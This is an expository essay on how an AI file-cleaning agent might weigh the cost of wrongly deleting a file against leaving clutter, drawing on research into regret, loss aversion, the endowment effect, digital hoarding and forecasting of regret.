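Several reasons to act can add up. Feldman distinguishes what a person usually does, what the situation or role calls for, and what other people generally do. In one experiment, students in Hong Kong judged coaches who lived in a society that valued action and had also just lost 4–0. The average answer was 2.81 on a scale from 1 (definitely more regret for the coach who did nothing) to 6 (definitely more for the one who acted), clearly below the midpoint of 3.5.

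An earlier failure affects expected regret only if it is a reason to change something. In another of Zeelenberg and colleagues' experiments, students compared two coaches whose amateur teams had lost heavily, one who then made changes and one who didn't. When the earlier loss was to another amateur team, 38 of 50 students expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret. When it was to top professionals, the students split 27 to 23, presumably because losing to professionals reveals little about an amateur team.

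A request to clean up is also a reason to act. If the user asks the agent to clear out the old drafts and exports in the project folder, deleting them is expected, and an agent that leaves them all in place resembles the coach who kept a losing team. The action effect may shrink or even reverse for those files, so it isn't a good reason to raise R for them. But if the agent also deletes scripts in that folder that the user never mentioned, it does something the user doesn't expect, and the action effect should apply in full.

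Vague requests make that line hard to draw. The user who wanted two spreadsheets merged and the desktop cleaned up did ask for some tidying. But if the user didn't mean to include the original spreadsheets, deleting them will seem as abnormal as a deletion nobody requested.

A folder's history can also affect whether leaving files in it looks careless. If a colleague recently sent a client an outdated price list from the folder, leaving other old price lists there will look careless. If the colleague had instead mistyped a price, the mistake would give no reason to delete anything, much like a defeat by professionals. An earlier wrongful deletion would presumably make caution the normal response, though neither set of experiments tested an earlier loss caused by acting.

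A user's request to delete a file affects only the extra regret that comes from acting, not the work of replacing the file if it is needed later. A user who asked an agent to delete old exports and then needs last year's figures still has to rebuild them.

It is less clear whether a request also shifts responsibility. When Zeelenberg and colleagues asked students about this directly in one experiment, they rated the passive coach more responsible than the active one after an earlier defeat, by an average of 5.2 to 3.2 out of 7. Differences in responsibility statistically accounted for the effect of the earlier result on regret. But in Feldman and Albarracín's experiment with the traders, 77% of participants held the one who switched more responsible, and the firm's culture made no significant difference. A user could therefore regret a deletion less because they had asked for a clean-up,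 but still hold the agent just as responsible for it.

### When the agent did the deleting

All these experiments concern people who made the decision themselves, whereas a user who finds a file missing after an agent's clean-up didn't delete it. Regret usually involves a sense of responsibility, and Zeelenberg and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 5% of people's biggest regrets concerned events beyond their control. The user may instead be angry with the agent, or may regret giving it the job, wording the request loosely or not having a backup.

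Regret over delegating works differently from regret over deleting, because a regretted deletion and leftover clutter both follow from the user's same decision to delegate. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026), a theoretical paper that lists delegation among its applications, measures regret by the gap between what a person got and what they believe they would have got by choosing differently.

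If the agent deletes a script the user wanted, the user may believe they would still have it had they not used the agent, so delegating lost them the script's full value. If the agent leaves 40 unwanted files in place, the folder is no more cluttered than it would have been without the agent, so the user has little reason to regret delegating unless they would otherwise have cleaned it by hand. The deletion still gives more cause for regret, but because of this difference in outcomes, not because acting is in itself more regrettable than failing to act.

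The same reasoning gives different answers in other cases. A user who thinks they would have deleted the script too has less reason to regret using the agent. Clutter that the agent created, such as a forgotten cloud server, would not exist if the user had done the work alone, so it can cause regret just as a deletion can.

Disappointment may matter as much as regret, and it depends on different things. In the last of the experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues, 37 of 50 students thought a coach who changed the team after a defeat would be more disappointed by another loss than a coach who didn't, because the change had raised hopes. Only 18 thought the coach who made the change would feel more regret. A user who gives an agent a messy folder expects an improvement, so both a mistaken deletion and leftover clutter can disappoint them. An agent that considered only regret would overlook this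 disappointment.

People's reactions may also depend on whether they think the agent made a choice. In *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher found that participants expected pleasant or unpleasant videos to affect viewers more when they had picked the videos themselves than when a computer had picked them at random. An AI agent doesn't delete files at random, but users may not think it decides to delete them as a person would, either. If they see it as closer to a person, losing a file to an agent could feel worse than losing the same file to a failed disk.

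Research on blame doesn't answer the question either. In the study of moral dilemmas, participants judged an AI the same whether or not it acted, so people may judge a tidying agent by the loss alone. But those participants were outsiders, and a user who has lost a year of lecture notes may judge differently.

Like the people who answered questions about Paul and George, an agent predicting a user's regret has to estimate someone else's feelings from a short description of what happened. Those people's answers change when "the same" becomes an option, so a developer shouldn't set R by asking users which of the two mistakes they would regret more. It would be better to let users rate each mistake separately, or say that they would mind both equally.

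A direct test would have an agent tidy people's real folders, then compare how people react to equal losses from files the agent deleted and files it failed to save. Researchers would need to ask about regret, anger, disappointment and blame separately, both when the user discovers the loss and some months later. They could also vary whether the request covered the missing file. The experiments with investors and coaches can't show how much that would matter to someone who left the decision to an agent.

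## Do people weigh a lost file more heavily than a tidier folder?

The action effect depends on how a bad outcome came about. Loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses over equal gains, would apply to a lost file even if a failing disk had destroyed it. If users are loss averse, R should be higher.

Economists usually demonstrate loss aversion with a bet. A coin toss pays $10 on heads and costs $10 on tails. On average the bet is worth nothing, so someone who weighed gains and losses equally would have no particular reason to refuse it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that most people find such bets "distinctly unattractive". In their theory, people judge each outcome x as a change from a reference point, often what they have now, and give it this value:

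v(x) = x^ρ for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for a loss

The loss aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), measures how much a loss counts relative to an equal gain. An exponent ρ (rho) below 1 makes each extra dollar matter less than the one before. With ρ at 1 and λ at 2, losing $10 is as bad as winning $20 is good, so a person accepts a coin toss that loses $10 on tails only if heads pays more than $20. When λ is 1, gains and losses count the same. People with a λ below 1 are "loss tolerant" and will accept some bets that lose money on average.

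### How large lambda is

The best-known estimate of loss aversion, 2.25, dates from 1992 and is the median for 25 graduate students who answered hypothetical questions. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The median in its 2021 working-paper version was lower, at 1.69, because some very high estimates pull up the mean. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) found a value of only 1.31 from 17 articles.

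Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with bets that mixed gains and losses, and reanalysed the original data with a single model. Brown and colleagues also included stock prices, game shows and transport surveys, and used the estimates each article reported.

Averaging can also raise the figure. If one person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another does the opposite (λ = 0.5), their average λ is 1.25, even though their attitudes balance out. Among studies that estimated λ for each participant, Brown and colleagues found that the reported means averaged 2.95 and the reported medians averaged 1.83.

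The choice of bets also matters, and much of the current dispute is about it. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) was a response to critics who had called loss aversion a fallacy. Its 17,720 participants included four large samples of US households. In three of these, people considered investments with an even chance of winning $100 or losing a set amount ($10, $25, $50 or $100). The researchers calculated λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss a person refused. The median was 2.0 in every household sample. It was also 2 among millionaires, who could easily afford to lose $100, so the refusals don't simply reflect a shortage of money.

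Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, got similar results with the same questions but argued that the questions were lopsided. The possible loss was never bigger than the gain, so random answers would give an average λ of 3.47. They then offered losses both smaller and larger than the gain, in random order. The table combines three of these experiments, each with about 400 people, and covers only the bets with equal gains and losses.

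| Possible gain and loss | Share who took the bet |
|---|---|
| $6 | 51% |
| $10 | 64% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $40 | 35% |
| $100 | 34% |

Loss aversion appeared only at the higher stakes. The average λ, the weight people give losses relative to gains, was 1.16 for losses of around $40 and 1.54 for losses of around $100. When the $6 bet involved real money, 69% of participants took it, although the researchers had first given them $8 to cover any losses, which may have made losing easier to accept.

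If files work the same way, λ could be close to 1 for an old export that takes five minutes to recreate and noticeably higher for a thesis chapter. An agent that applied one λ to everything would then be too cautious about trivial files.

### People who mind losses less

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) raised a different doubt, about who takes part in these studies. They offered a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Only 28% of their students accepted it, compared with 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 US adults. Economists had predicted about 30% for both groups.

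Across three representative surveys with 3,000 people in total, about half were loss tolerant. The method helped reveal this because a computer chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, and it offered bets that lost money on average to people who seemed likely to accept them. An earlier survey of the general population used 56 bets, none of which lost money on average, so loss-tolerant people had little chance to show their preference. But the method can't explain the whole result, because the same method classed only 16% to 32% of students as loss tolerant.

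Participants seem to have treated losing points as a real loss, even though they were gambling with the researchers' money. They received points worth $15 before the main set of questions and could lose only those points. Chapman and colleagues compared two models of their choices. A model that counted every outcome, including the $15, as a gain from zero predicted 59% of choices, while one that counted lost points as losses predicted 74%. Only 39% of people preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so they didn't simply enjoy gambling.

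The stakes were small, so these results fit fairly well with those of Zeif and Yechiam. They are weaker evidence about someone who might lose a month's work, but they do make it unsafe for a developer to assume that every user has a λ of 2.

A developer also can't guess λ from a user's background. Chapman and colleagues found that people with more education were more loss averse, while Mrkva and colleagues found they were less so. How much a person knows about the thing they might lose may be a better guide. Among 360 European car buyers, those who knew more about a feature such as fuel economy were less loss averse about that feature, but their knowledge of it was much less strongly linked to loss aversion about other features. By analogy, someone who knows a project folder well might mind losing a file from it less than someone who has forgotten what most of the files are.

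### From bets to belongings

Deleting a file is more like giving up a possession than tossing a coin. People typically ask more to part with something than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that losing the item matters more to the seller than gaining it matters to the buyer.

How to calculate λ from the price gap depends on whether buyers feel the money they spend as a loss. They do in the simplest model described in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023). In that model, if the item is worth G and money counts in proportion to its amount, the owner asks λG and the buyer offers G/λ, so the ratio of the two prices is λ². A seller's price twice the buyer's would then imply a λ of about 1.4. Mrkva and colleagues instead took the ratio itself as λ, which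 makes sense only if buyers don't feel spending as a loss.

It is also doubtful that the endowment effect and the refusal of bets have the same cause. Mrkva and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation of 0.55 between a person's λ for bets and their price gap for a model car. Zeif and Yechiam used lottery tickets and found a correlation of only about 0.17. In four surveys with 4,000 US adults, Chapman, Dean and their coauthors found the endowment effect but little sign that it was related to loss aversion for bets. A λ measured with coin tosses may therefore be a very poor predictor of how a user would feel about losing a file.

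One rival explanation is caution. If a person thinks something is worth somewhere between $20 and $100, they may refuse to sell it for less than $100 and refuse to pay more than $20. The same could easily be true of an old dataset whose use its owner barely remembers. Such an owner hesitates because they don't know how big the loss would be, not because they give extra weight to a known loss. More information about the file might be enough for them to decide.

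People may also keep files out of inertia, because keeping them requires no decision. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) lists inertia among the alternative explanations. If inertia is the reason, a user's full hard drive doesn't prove that they would be upset if an agent cleared some of it.

### Measurements for digital things

No one seems to have published an estimate of λ for individual files. The closest evidence comes from a study of ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. In *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017) asked 149 people at the University of Kent to imagine losing access to every file on their computer. On average, they wanted £547 in compensation for the loss but would pay only £276 to get the files back, a ratio of about 2.

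In this survey the files disappeared without the owner's consent, which is closer to an agent's mistake than a voluntary sale is. Some people imagined causing the loss themselves, and others imagined that a virus had caused it. The prices did not differ detectably between the two groups, although a survey of this size could miss a moderate difference.

But the survey's questions were hypothetical and covered a whole computer. People's budgets limit what they can offer to pay, but not what they can demand. Respondents gave both prices for the same files and weren't asked to value a tidier folder. The survey supports an endowment effect for files in general but doesn't show how a user would compare one lost draft with 40 pieces of clutter.

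Research on digital services suggests that how heavily people weigh a loss depends on the kind of item. In *Digital transformation and possession attachment*, Fritze, Eisingerich and Benkenstein (2018) asked students to imagine buying or selling an account with an online service. For a payment service, sellers wanted about $7 and buyers offered about $4, whether or not they imagined being users of it. For a music service, sellers and buyers showed no clear overall difference. These accounts are only loosely comparable to files, but a single loss-aversion coefficient (λ) for tax records, playlists and family photographs would be hard to defend.

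Language models' own valuations can't be relied on to estimate how much people mind a loss. In the neutral version of the task in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), all the models tested priced consumer goods lower when selling than when buying, which is the reverse of what people do. An agent might therefore underestimate how much an owner would mind losing a file.

### Why lambda is not the cost ratio

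Lambda compares a loss and a gain of the same size, but an agent's two mistakes are rarely the same size. Suppose a user would need 50 minutes to rebuild a lost draft of a thesis chapter from an older copy, while a stray temporary file would waste one minute. The material ratio is 50 before any psychological weighting. If the lost draft counts double and the wasted minute counts once, with ρ at 1, R becomes 100.

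Setting R to 2 because λ is about 2 would therefore be a serious mistake, since the draft would then count as worth no more than the temporary file. In most cases, the difference in the files' worth will matter far more than the exact value of λ. For the same draft, an R that includes loss aversion would be about 66 with the lower meta-analytic figure of 1.31, about 98 with 1.955, and 25 for a loss-tolerant user with a λ of 0.5.

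λ can still change a close decision. In the earlier example of 40 old files, R was 12 for material loss alone, and keeping the files was better if R was above 19. A λ of 1.31 raises R to about 16, which still favors deleting them, while a λ of 1.955 raises it to about 23, which favors keeping them.

The doubling also assumes that 50 lost minutes are 50 times as bad as one. The 1992 study estimated ρ at 0.88, which means that the weight of an amount grows somewhat more slowly than the amount itself. With that exponent, the ratio for the thesis draft falls from 100 to about 70, even though the study's λ is 2.25 rather than 2.

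Developers also have to avoid counting loss aversion twice. If they ask users how much compensation they would want for a lost file, the answer may already include any extra weight users give to losses. Multiplying it by the loss-aversion coefficient λ would add that weight again. The multiplication makes sense only if the starting figure measures a purely material loss, such as the time needed to redo the work.

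### What the user takes for granted

Whether something counts as a loss depends on the reference point. Calling the draft a loss and the tidier folder a gain assumes that the user compares the result with the folder as it is now. A user who has just told an agent to clean up may already think of the folder as clean. Any clutter the agent leaves is then also a loss, because the folder is worse than the user expected.

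Also, someone who asks an agent to clear out a folder of old drafts may no longer count on having any of them, even if one would still be useful. Losing that draft would then be more like missing a gain. The table shows how R changes for the thesis draft and the temporary file with λ at 2 and ρ at 1.

| What the user takes for granted | Cost of losing the draft | Cost of the leftover file | R |
|---|---|---|---|
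| The draft is there and the folder is messy | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| The draft is there and the folder is clean | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| The draft is gone and the folder is messy | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| The draft is gone and the folder is clean | 50 | 2 | 25 |

So the same user, with the same files and the same λ, could have an R anywhere from 25 to 100. Bergman and colleagues had the first row in mind when they explained the reluctance to delete by loss aversion, and that row suits people sorting their own files. The second row may be more typical of people who hand the job to an agent, since they want a clean folder and assume anything important will survive. In that case loss aversion applies to both mistakes and cancels out, so R equals the material ratio.

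Researchers know little about which reference point people would use here. About three-quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected used zero, and only 3% used people's expectations. In the representative survey by Chapman and colleagues, zero predicted choices better overall than any alternative they tried. But in the longer set of questions, at least one alternative worked better for 47% of participants.

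An agent may be able to tell from the request whether the user has already written off a file. "Delete the temporary files" gives no sign that the user has written off the thesis draft, whereas "clear out my old drafts, I'm finished with them" does. The agent's own messages could also shift the reference point. If it says the folder is clean and the user then finds 12 temporary files, those files may annoy the user more than they did before the agent started.

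## How do people decide what to keep and what to delete?

Another way to estimate R is to look at what people do with their own papers and files. Someone who keeps a file they will almost certainly never need may mind losing it far more than they mind the clutter. People keep most of what they have, but several of their reasons have little to do with fear of losing something. An agent therefore can't work out a user's R just from how full their folders are.

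### An office move

In 2001, Steve Whittaker and Julia Hirschberg published a study of workers in an industrial research lab who were about to move offices. The workers spent hours sorting and got rid of only 22% of their archives, as Bergman and colleagues report. Whittaker and Hirschberg had expected them to throw out large amounts of paper, because more information was publicly available in digital form and the workers' jobs and interests had changed.

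Unique documents made up 49% of the archives. The rest was copies of publicly available documents and material the owner hadn't read. Someone who throws out a copy of a public report can usually get another, so the harm from a mistake doesn't explain very well why people kept so many copies.

Workers who filed their papers built up larger archives than those who left them in piles, and used those archives less often. Whittaker and Hirschberg suggest that filers put documents away before knowing whether the documents would be useful, then kept them because they didn't want to waste the effort of organising them. An agent should therefore be careful about assuming that a neatly filed document is valuable.

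This is better evidence than a full hard drive because people who were moving had to pack any paper they kept and find somewhere to put it. But packing a whole drawer is quicker than deciding about every sheet in it.

### How often people delete

In *Deletion Considered Harmful*, Englefield and Beale (2025) asked 51 people how they manage the files, emails and other material on their computers. The participants included professionals, musicians, students and retired people. Each person rated how much they used each of five tactics, and the researchers converted the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

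| Tactic | What a score of 1 means | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Actively manages everything | 0.875 |
| Filing | Puts everything they manage into named categories | 0.875 |
| Timeliness | Deals with things as soon as they arrive | 0.875 |
| Ontology | Maintains a sophisticated filing system | 0.75 |
| Deletion | Always deletes things that have no potential value left | 0.25 |

Englefield and Beale then grouped the answers statistically into nine patterns. In the most common one, which covered 22% of the reported behaviour, people scored only 0.09 on deletion but at least 0.96 on every other tactic. Deletion was high in three patterns, which together covered 20%. In one of these, people used every tactic heavily. In another, which covered 4%, they organised almost nothing and deleted most of what they no longer needed.

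Even very organised people mostly don't delete. Englefield and Beale think these people have learned from experience that deleting isn't worthwhile. They support this by comparing how much people delete with how easily those people find things.

### Does deleting make things harder to find?

Participants rated whether they could usually find things easily, both for their current work and from earlier projects. Those who deleted more reported slightly less success, with a correlation of −0.215 for current work and −0.141 for earlier projects (0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one). They were also slightly less satisfied with finding things, with a correlation of −0.181 in both cases.

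These relationships are weak. Respondents reported success in finding things for current work in 88% of the answers that showed little deletion and 78% of those that showed a lot. For earlier projects, the figures were 66% and 55%. Englefield and Beale write that deletion helps only about 13–18% of the people who do a lot of it, but they seem to have taken those figures from shares of all the answers. Heavy deleters gave only about a quarter of the answers, and most of these deleters could find what they wanted.

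The results may also be less certain than they look. The questions were about particular types of item, so each person probably answered several times, and the reported significance levels fit roughly 300 answers. Six answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of six people. If there were only 51 independent answers, chance could easily explain even the largest of these correlations.

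Filing could also explain some of the pattern. People who filed more tended to delete less, with a correlation of −0.252, and Englefield and Beale report that people who file more tend to find things more easily. If the correlation between filing and finding were 0.5, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.13 between deleting and finding, even if deletion did no harm. People may also delete more because they can't find things.

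The study also relied on people's own reports, and it didn't distinguish deleted files from files that were still there but hard to find. It gives some reason to doubt that a thorough clear-out makes things much easier to find, though it doesn't establish that deletion is harmful. If a clear-out doesn't help much, leftover clutter does less harm than people assume, and R should be higher.

### Why people say they keep things

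Sweeten, Sillence and Neave questioned 45 people for *Digital hoarding behaviours* (2018), a study of people who accumulate large amounts of digital material. Participants kept things because they might need them later, wanted evidence, felt attached to them, or found deleting too much effort.

Each of these reasons should affect an agent's decision differently. Someone who thinks they might need a file later is making a claim about p, the chance that deleting it would be a mistake. Keeping a file as evidence has more to do with R. The owner will probably never need an email that proves what a client agreed to, but losing it could be very expensive in a dispute. Attachment can make a file worth keeping even if its owner never opens it again. Effort affects neither number.

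People seem to keep work email for several of these reasons. In a survey of more than 400 people, some told the psychologist Nick Neave and his colleagues that they had many thousands of emails and never deleted any. They kept work messages as possible evidence of what they had done, as reminders of unfinished tasks, or "just in case".

One person quoted by Refractor, a technology news site, kept an email with the dates of a colleague's maternity leave. They knew they would never need it, but liked "the security of knowing that you have got it". An agent that considered only future use would delete the email, and the owner would lose that reassurance if they found out it was gone.

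Sometimes the user's employer effectively decides what to keep. A report from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found that job demands are typically what stops people from deleting data. It distinguishes four types of digital hoarder: the collector, the accidental hoarder, the anxious hoarder and the "hoarder by instruction", who keeps data because an employer expects it. According to Refractor, hoarders by instruction are less attached to their files and more willing to delete them once they are no longer needed. Their own R may be low while their employer's is high, so an agent working on company files would need to know the employer's rules.

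Other people want to delete things but don't manage to. In *I feel stupid I can’t delete*, Ramokapane, Rashid and Such interviewed 26 users of cloud storage and concluded that attempts to delete failed partly because users lacked information about how to do it. When a file remains for that reason, its presence isn't evidence of how much the owner would miss it.

### What clutter costs people

The most direct harm from clutter is slower search. Bergman and colleagues cite experiments in which people took longer to spot a target when more irrelevant items surrounded it. Englefield and Beale describe how Gmail's web version can store many drafts of one message that differ by only a word or so. All of them turn up in a later search, and the user has to work out which one they sent.

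Clutter can also make people feel worse. Bergman and colleagues mention guilt about being disorganised. The Conversation (2022) described a survey of 846 people in which digital hoarding statistically explained 37% of anxiety, presumably meaning 37% of the variation in anxiety between people. This strong link doesn't show that the files caused the anxiety. Anxious people may find it harder to delete things, in which case an agent that cleared their folders could make them more anxious.

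Keeping files is also a security risk, because a forgotten file can do serious harm. Hellmich and Dinneen (2022) argue in *Making space for the future* that stored data is a liability, since nobody can generally hack or steal data that no longer exists. If a stranger gets into someone's cloud account, an old passport scan is much more dangerous than an old draft. People don't necessarily act on this risk. CREST found that workers responsible for data protection kept more files than other workers, and that its participants kept hoarding even though they knew it could harm them and their organisation.

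People may leave clutter alone partly because each item wastes little time on its own. Suppose 1,000 stray files add ten hours a year to someone's searches. That averages 36 seconds per file, and saving 36 seconds a year is hardly worth the time it takes to open a file and decide whether to delete it. The owner can therefore reasonably keep each file and still lose ten hours a year to all of them together.

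### Moving files out of the way

GrayArea, the folder with a gray strip for unimportant files, was meant to make it easier to decide what to keep and what to delete. The results below show how people cleaned their folders with and without the strip. They are averages for the 78 participants whose logs reached Bergman and colleagues; antivirus software blocked the logs of the other 18.

| What participants did with their files | Without the strip | With the strip |
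|---|---|---|
| Left them in place | 80% | 67% |
| Moved them to the strip | Not available | 23% |
| Deleted them | 20% | 10% |

Participants deleted half as much when they could move files to a strip instead. Bergman and colleagues conclude that the 23% of files moved there included about 10% that people would otherwise have deleted and 13% that they would otherwise have left in place. Only 3% of participants found it easier to decide to delete a file than to move it to the strip, and 16% saw no difference.

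People's use of the strip is better evidence about R than a full folder, because effort can't easily explain it. Moving a file to the strip and deleting it both require the person to look at the file, decide and act. If people choose the strip instead of deleting the file, they probably value being able to get it back.

But the instructions pushed them in that direction. Participants were told to delete a file only if it was unimportant and they were sure they wouldn't need it again, and to use the strip if they thought they might want it. Someone following those instructions would have deleted very little, whatever their own R. The cleaning was also simulated, and participants knew their real files were safe, which may have made them more willing to delete than usual.

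Folder size seems to have mattered too. Without the strip, participants deleted an average of 3.2 files from folders that held an average of 41, or about 8% of all the files. The table's average of 20% is higher because it weights every participant equally, so people with large folders must have deleted a smaller share. Perhaps people get tired of deciding after a few files.

Many people already had their own ways of doing what GrayArea does. In an earlier survey of 84 computer users by some of the same researchers, 79% had moved less important files out of the way, for example to a general archive folder or a CD.

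But an agent shouldn't assume that everyone wants files kept out of sight like this. Some of the 20 participants in *What users want from cloud deletion and the information they need* (2022) wanted to be able to recover deleted data for longer than cloud services allow, while others wanted it gone completely and at once. For someone getting rid of old medical records, a copy left in an archive folder may be the worst kind of clutter.

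### Letting a tool decide

Englefield and Beale write that people are typically unwilling to leave deletion to an algorithm, but they didn't test this. Vitale, Odom and McGrenere, in *Keeping and Discarding Personal Data* (2019), explored it by showing 16 people in Vancouver short videos of five imagined tools:

- a spiral on each folder that showed its age, or on each music playlist that showed how often the user had played it
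- a recommender that listed items the user might want to trash, archive or move
- a folder that deleted itself on a date the user had chosen
- a phone app that uninstalled itself in the same way
- a set of rules the user could write in advance, such as deleting selfies older than two months when space is low

Participants differed widely on automatic deletion. One said they "would be terrified" to put anything in the folder that deleted itself, while another liked it a lot. A professional photographer whose reputation depended on never losing a shoot wanted full control over what happened to her files. A human resources specialist, tired of sorting through her data every two or three months, loved the idea of setting rules once.

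Some of these people wanted both control and convenience. One woman disliked software that "tries to think for you", but saw an advantage in the rules because she would already have made the decision herself. A user like her may accept an agent that follows a rule she wrote ("delete installers after a month") but not one that makes its own judgments.

Another participant, an administrator in a government agency, kept very little and described herself as "not at all reluctant to delete things". But she didn't know if she would trust a computer to delete anything she hadn't reviewed. Her R may well have been low. She worried that the tool would pick the wrong files, which is a doubt about how well it estimates p. An agent that responded by deleting less would leave her with clutter she didn't want. It would do better to show her the list of files it planned to delete before deleting any.

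The kind of item also mattered. Participants were more relaxed about deleting apps, which they could download again, and photos they had already posted elsewhere. They were more careful with work files and documents that had taken a long time to create. One participant objected to a tool recommending deletion just because nobody had opened a file for six months, since people sometimes save files in case they need them later. These responses fit an R that depends on how hard the item would be to replace.

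Vitale and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so the study can't show how common each attitude is. The participants also watched videos of tools that didn't exist, so none of their own files were at risk. Someone who loved the idea of automatic rules might feel differently the first time a rule deleted something they wanted to keep.

### What a full folder reveals about R

People often don't know what they have kept. Khan, Hyun and colleagues (2018), in *Forgotten But Not Gone*, showed 100 people ten files each from their own cloud storage. They had forgotten that half of the files were there, and 83% of participants wanted to delete at least one file. Once people have forgotten a file, fear of losing it can't be why they still keep it.

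A larger study found much the same. In *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage*, Khan, Tran and colleagues had 108 people judge 3,525 of their own files. The participants considered 38% of the files not worth keeping and wanted to delete more than nine in ten of those. The researchers sought out files that might be sensitive, so 38% may not be typical of a whole account.

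About eight months later, the researchers asked 16 of the participants about some of the files they had wanted to delete or protect. Only one had deleted any by hand since. The others still had files they had said they didn't want, presumably because deleting them meant logging in and finding them again.

A small calculation shows how badly this can mislead an agent. Keeping the 40 old files, each with a 5% chance of being wanted, was the better choice if R was above 19, but that assumed deleting took no effort. Now let e be the user's effort in checking and deleting one file, measured in the same units as the cost of leaving one item of clutter. The user should delete the file only if:

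0.95 > 0.05R + e

| Effort per file (e) | The user keeps the file if R is |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 19 |
| 0.5 | above 9 |
| 0.9 | above 1 |
| 0.95 or more | anything above 0 |

An agent that saw the user keep these files, but didn't account for the effort of deleting them, would conclude that R was above 19 when the true figure might be 2. Since the agent would do most of that work itself, a user who has never deleted anything might be glad for it to delete quite freely. Of the nine people in Vitale and colleagues' study who tended to keep most of their data, five were unhappy about it.

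Deliberately keeping a file is better evidence that a user wants it than never getting around to deleting it. If a user looks through a folder, deletes 30 files and leaves ten, they have probably decided that those ten are worth keeping. The same is true if they restore a file from the trash, or archive it when they could have deleted it just as easily. In each case the user has already made an effort, so avoiding effort can't be the main reason the file survived.

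Even a deliberate choice to delete isn't final. When the 16 participants looked again at 136 files they had wanted to delete, they changed their minds about 14% of them, mostly because they realised the file might be useful after all, and otherwise because it had sentimental value. If each change of mind counted as a wrongful deletion, deleting these files would have been the better choice only for someone with an R below about 6, which is a low threshold for files their owners had wanted to delete. But the participants changed their minds because somebody showed them the files again. If the files had been deleted eight months earlier, many of the owners might never have thought of them.

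## Should an agent plan for the regret people expect, the regret they feel, or only the loss itself?

People often expect to regret a decision and then don't. In *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making* (Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2016), 108 people kept an online diary for eight days. Each day, they rated how much they regretted a decision they had made and how much they expected to regret one they were about to make. They regretted 30% of the past decisions but expected to regret 70% of the coming ones. If users are as pessimistic about deletion, an agent that plans for the regret they expect will keep far more files than one that plans for the regret they feel.

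The gap between expected and felt regret may not all be error, though. Participants used various strategies to prevent regret, and expecting regret can make someone careful enough to avoid it. A user who expects to regret deleting a folder may open it first, rescue two files and have nothing to regret. An agent that dismissed the user's forecast and deleted the folder unchecked could cause the regret the user had expected.

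### Forecasts that are too high or too low

In *Predicting with your head, not your heart*, Buchanan, Buchanan and Kadey (2019) asked 51 students how much they would regret losing a guessing game, which the researchers had rigged so that everyone lost. The students felt less regret than they had forecast. One common explanation is that people rationalise a loss faster than they expect to. Another is that when forecasting, they think only about the loss and forget everything else that will occupy them afterwards.

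In a second study, the error disappeared when participants first focused on the thoughts that come with regret rather than the feelings. An agent may therefore do better to ask "What would you do if this file were gone?" than "How upset would you be?"

The amount of regret people report also depends on when they are asked. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, surveyed customers at a restaurant with a dessert buffet. Before the meal, dieters rated how much they expected to regret eating dessert, and their ratings averaged 4.32 on a scale from 1 to 7. Other dieters, asked just after eating it, averaged 2.50. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the forecasts included people who planned to skip dessert, while the later ratings came only from people who had eaten it. But in an experiment with smokers, regret was weaker soon after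 the behaviour than long after it. An agent that asks for feedback right after a clean-up may likewise hear less regret than it would six months later.

People can also underestimate their regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, had students arrange household products by price in two different ways and choose the arrangement they thought was right, for a chance to win $10. Some then learned that the arrangement they had rejected was the right one. Their regret averaged 146 on a 225-millimetre line, compared with 104 for students who only imagined this result. The 146 average excludes 12 participants who doubted the prize or thought the researchers had rigged the games. They reported less regret, and including them would lower the average to about 125.

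An earlier experiment with a similar game found the opposite error. Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspect this was because its losers got a small consolation prize and had three minutes to get over the loss before anyone asked how they felt. An older copy of a lost file might reduce regret in the same way as a consolation prize. Fernandez-Duque and Landers also cite research in which people underestimated how much they would regret following bad advice and overestimated how much they would regret refusing good advice. If the same is true of advice from software, a user who approves an agent's list of deletions may regret a mistake more than they expected.

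The results in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* were mixed too. People overestimated their regret over a failed negotiation, while students who got better marks than expected slightly underestimated theirs. The paper recommends that people making decisions discount the regret they expect. That may be good advice on average, but no single discount would correct both overestimates and underestimates.

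### Fear of discarding

People with hoarding disorder, who have persistent difficulty parting with possessions, are an extreme test of these forecasts. Frost, Ong and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral and Emotional Consequences of Thought Listing Versus Cognitive Restructuring During Discarding*, compared them with people without the disorder. Each participant decided whether to keep or discard one of their own possessions and a magazine they had just acquired.

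Participants with hoarding disorder expected more distress from discarding than the comparison group did, and expected it to last longer. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in what they discarded, and distress among those with the disorder fell after discarding. How much someone dreads a loss may therefore be a poor guide to what they would choose.

The fall in distress was unrelated to whether participants had discarded anything, so it doesn't show that they got used to losing things. Time, or having made the decision, may have helped just as much. Participants also made the choice themselves, and someone who discovers that an agent has chosen for them may not recover in the same way.

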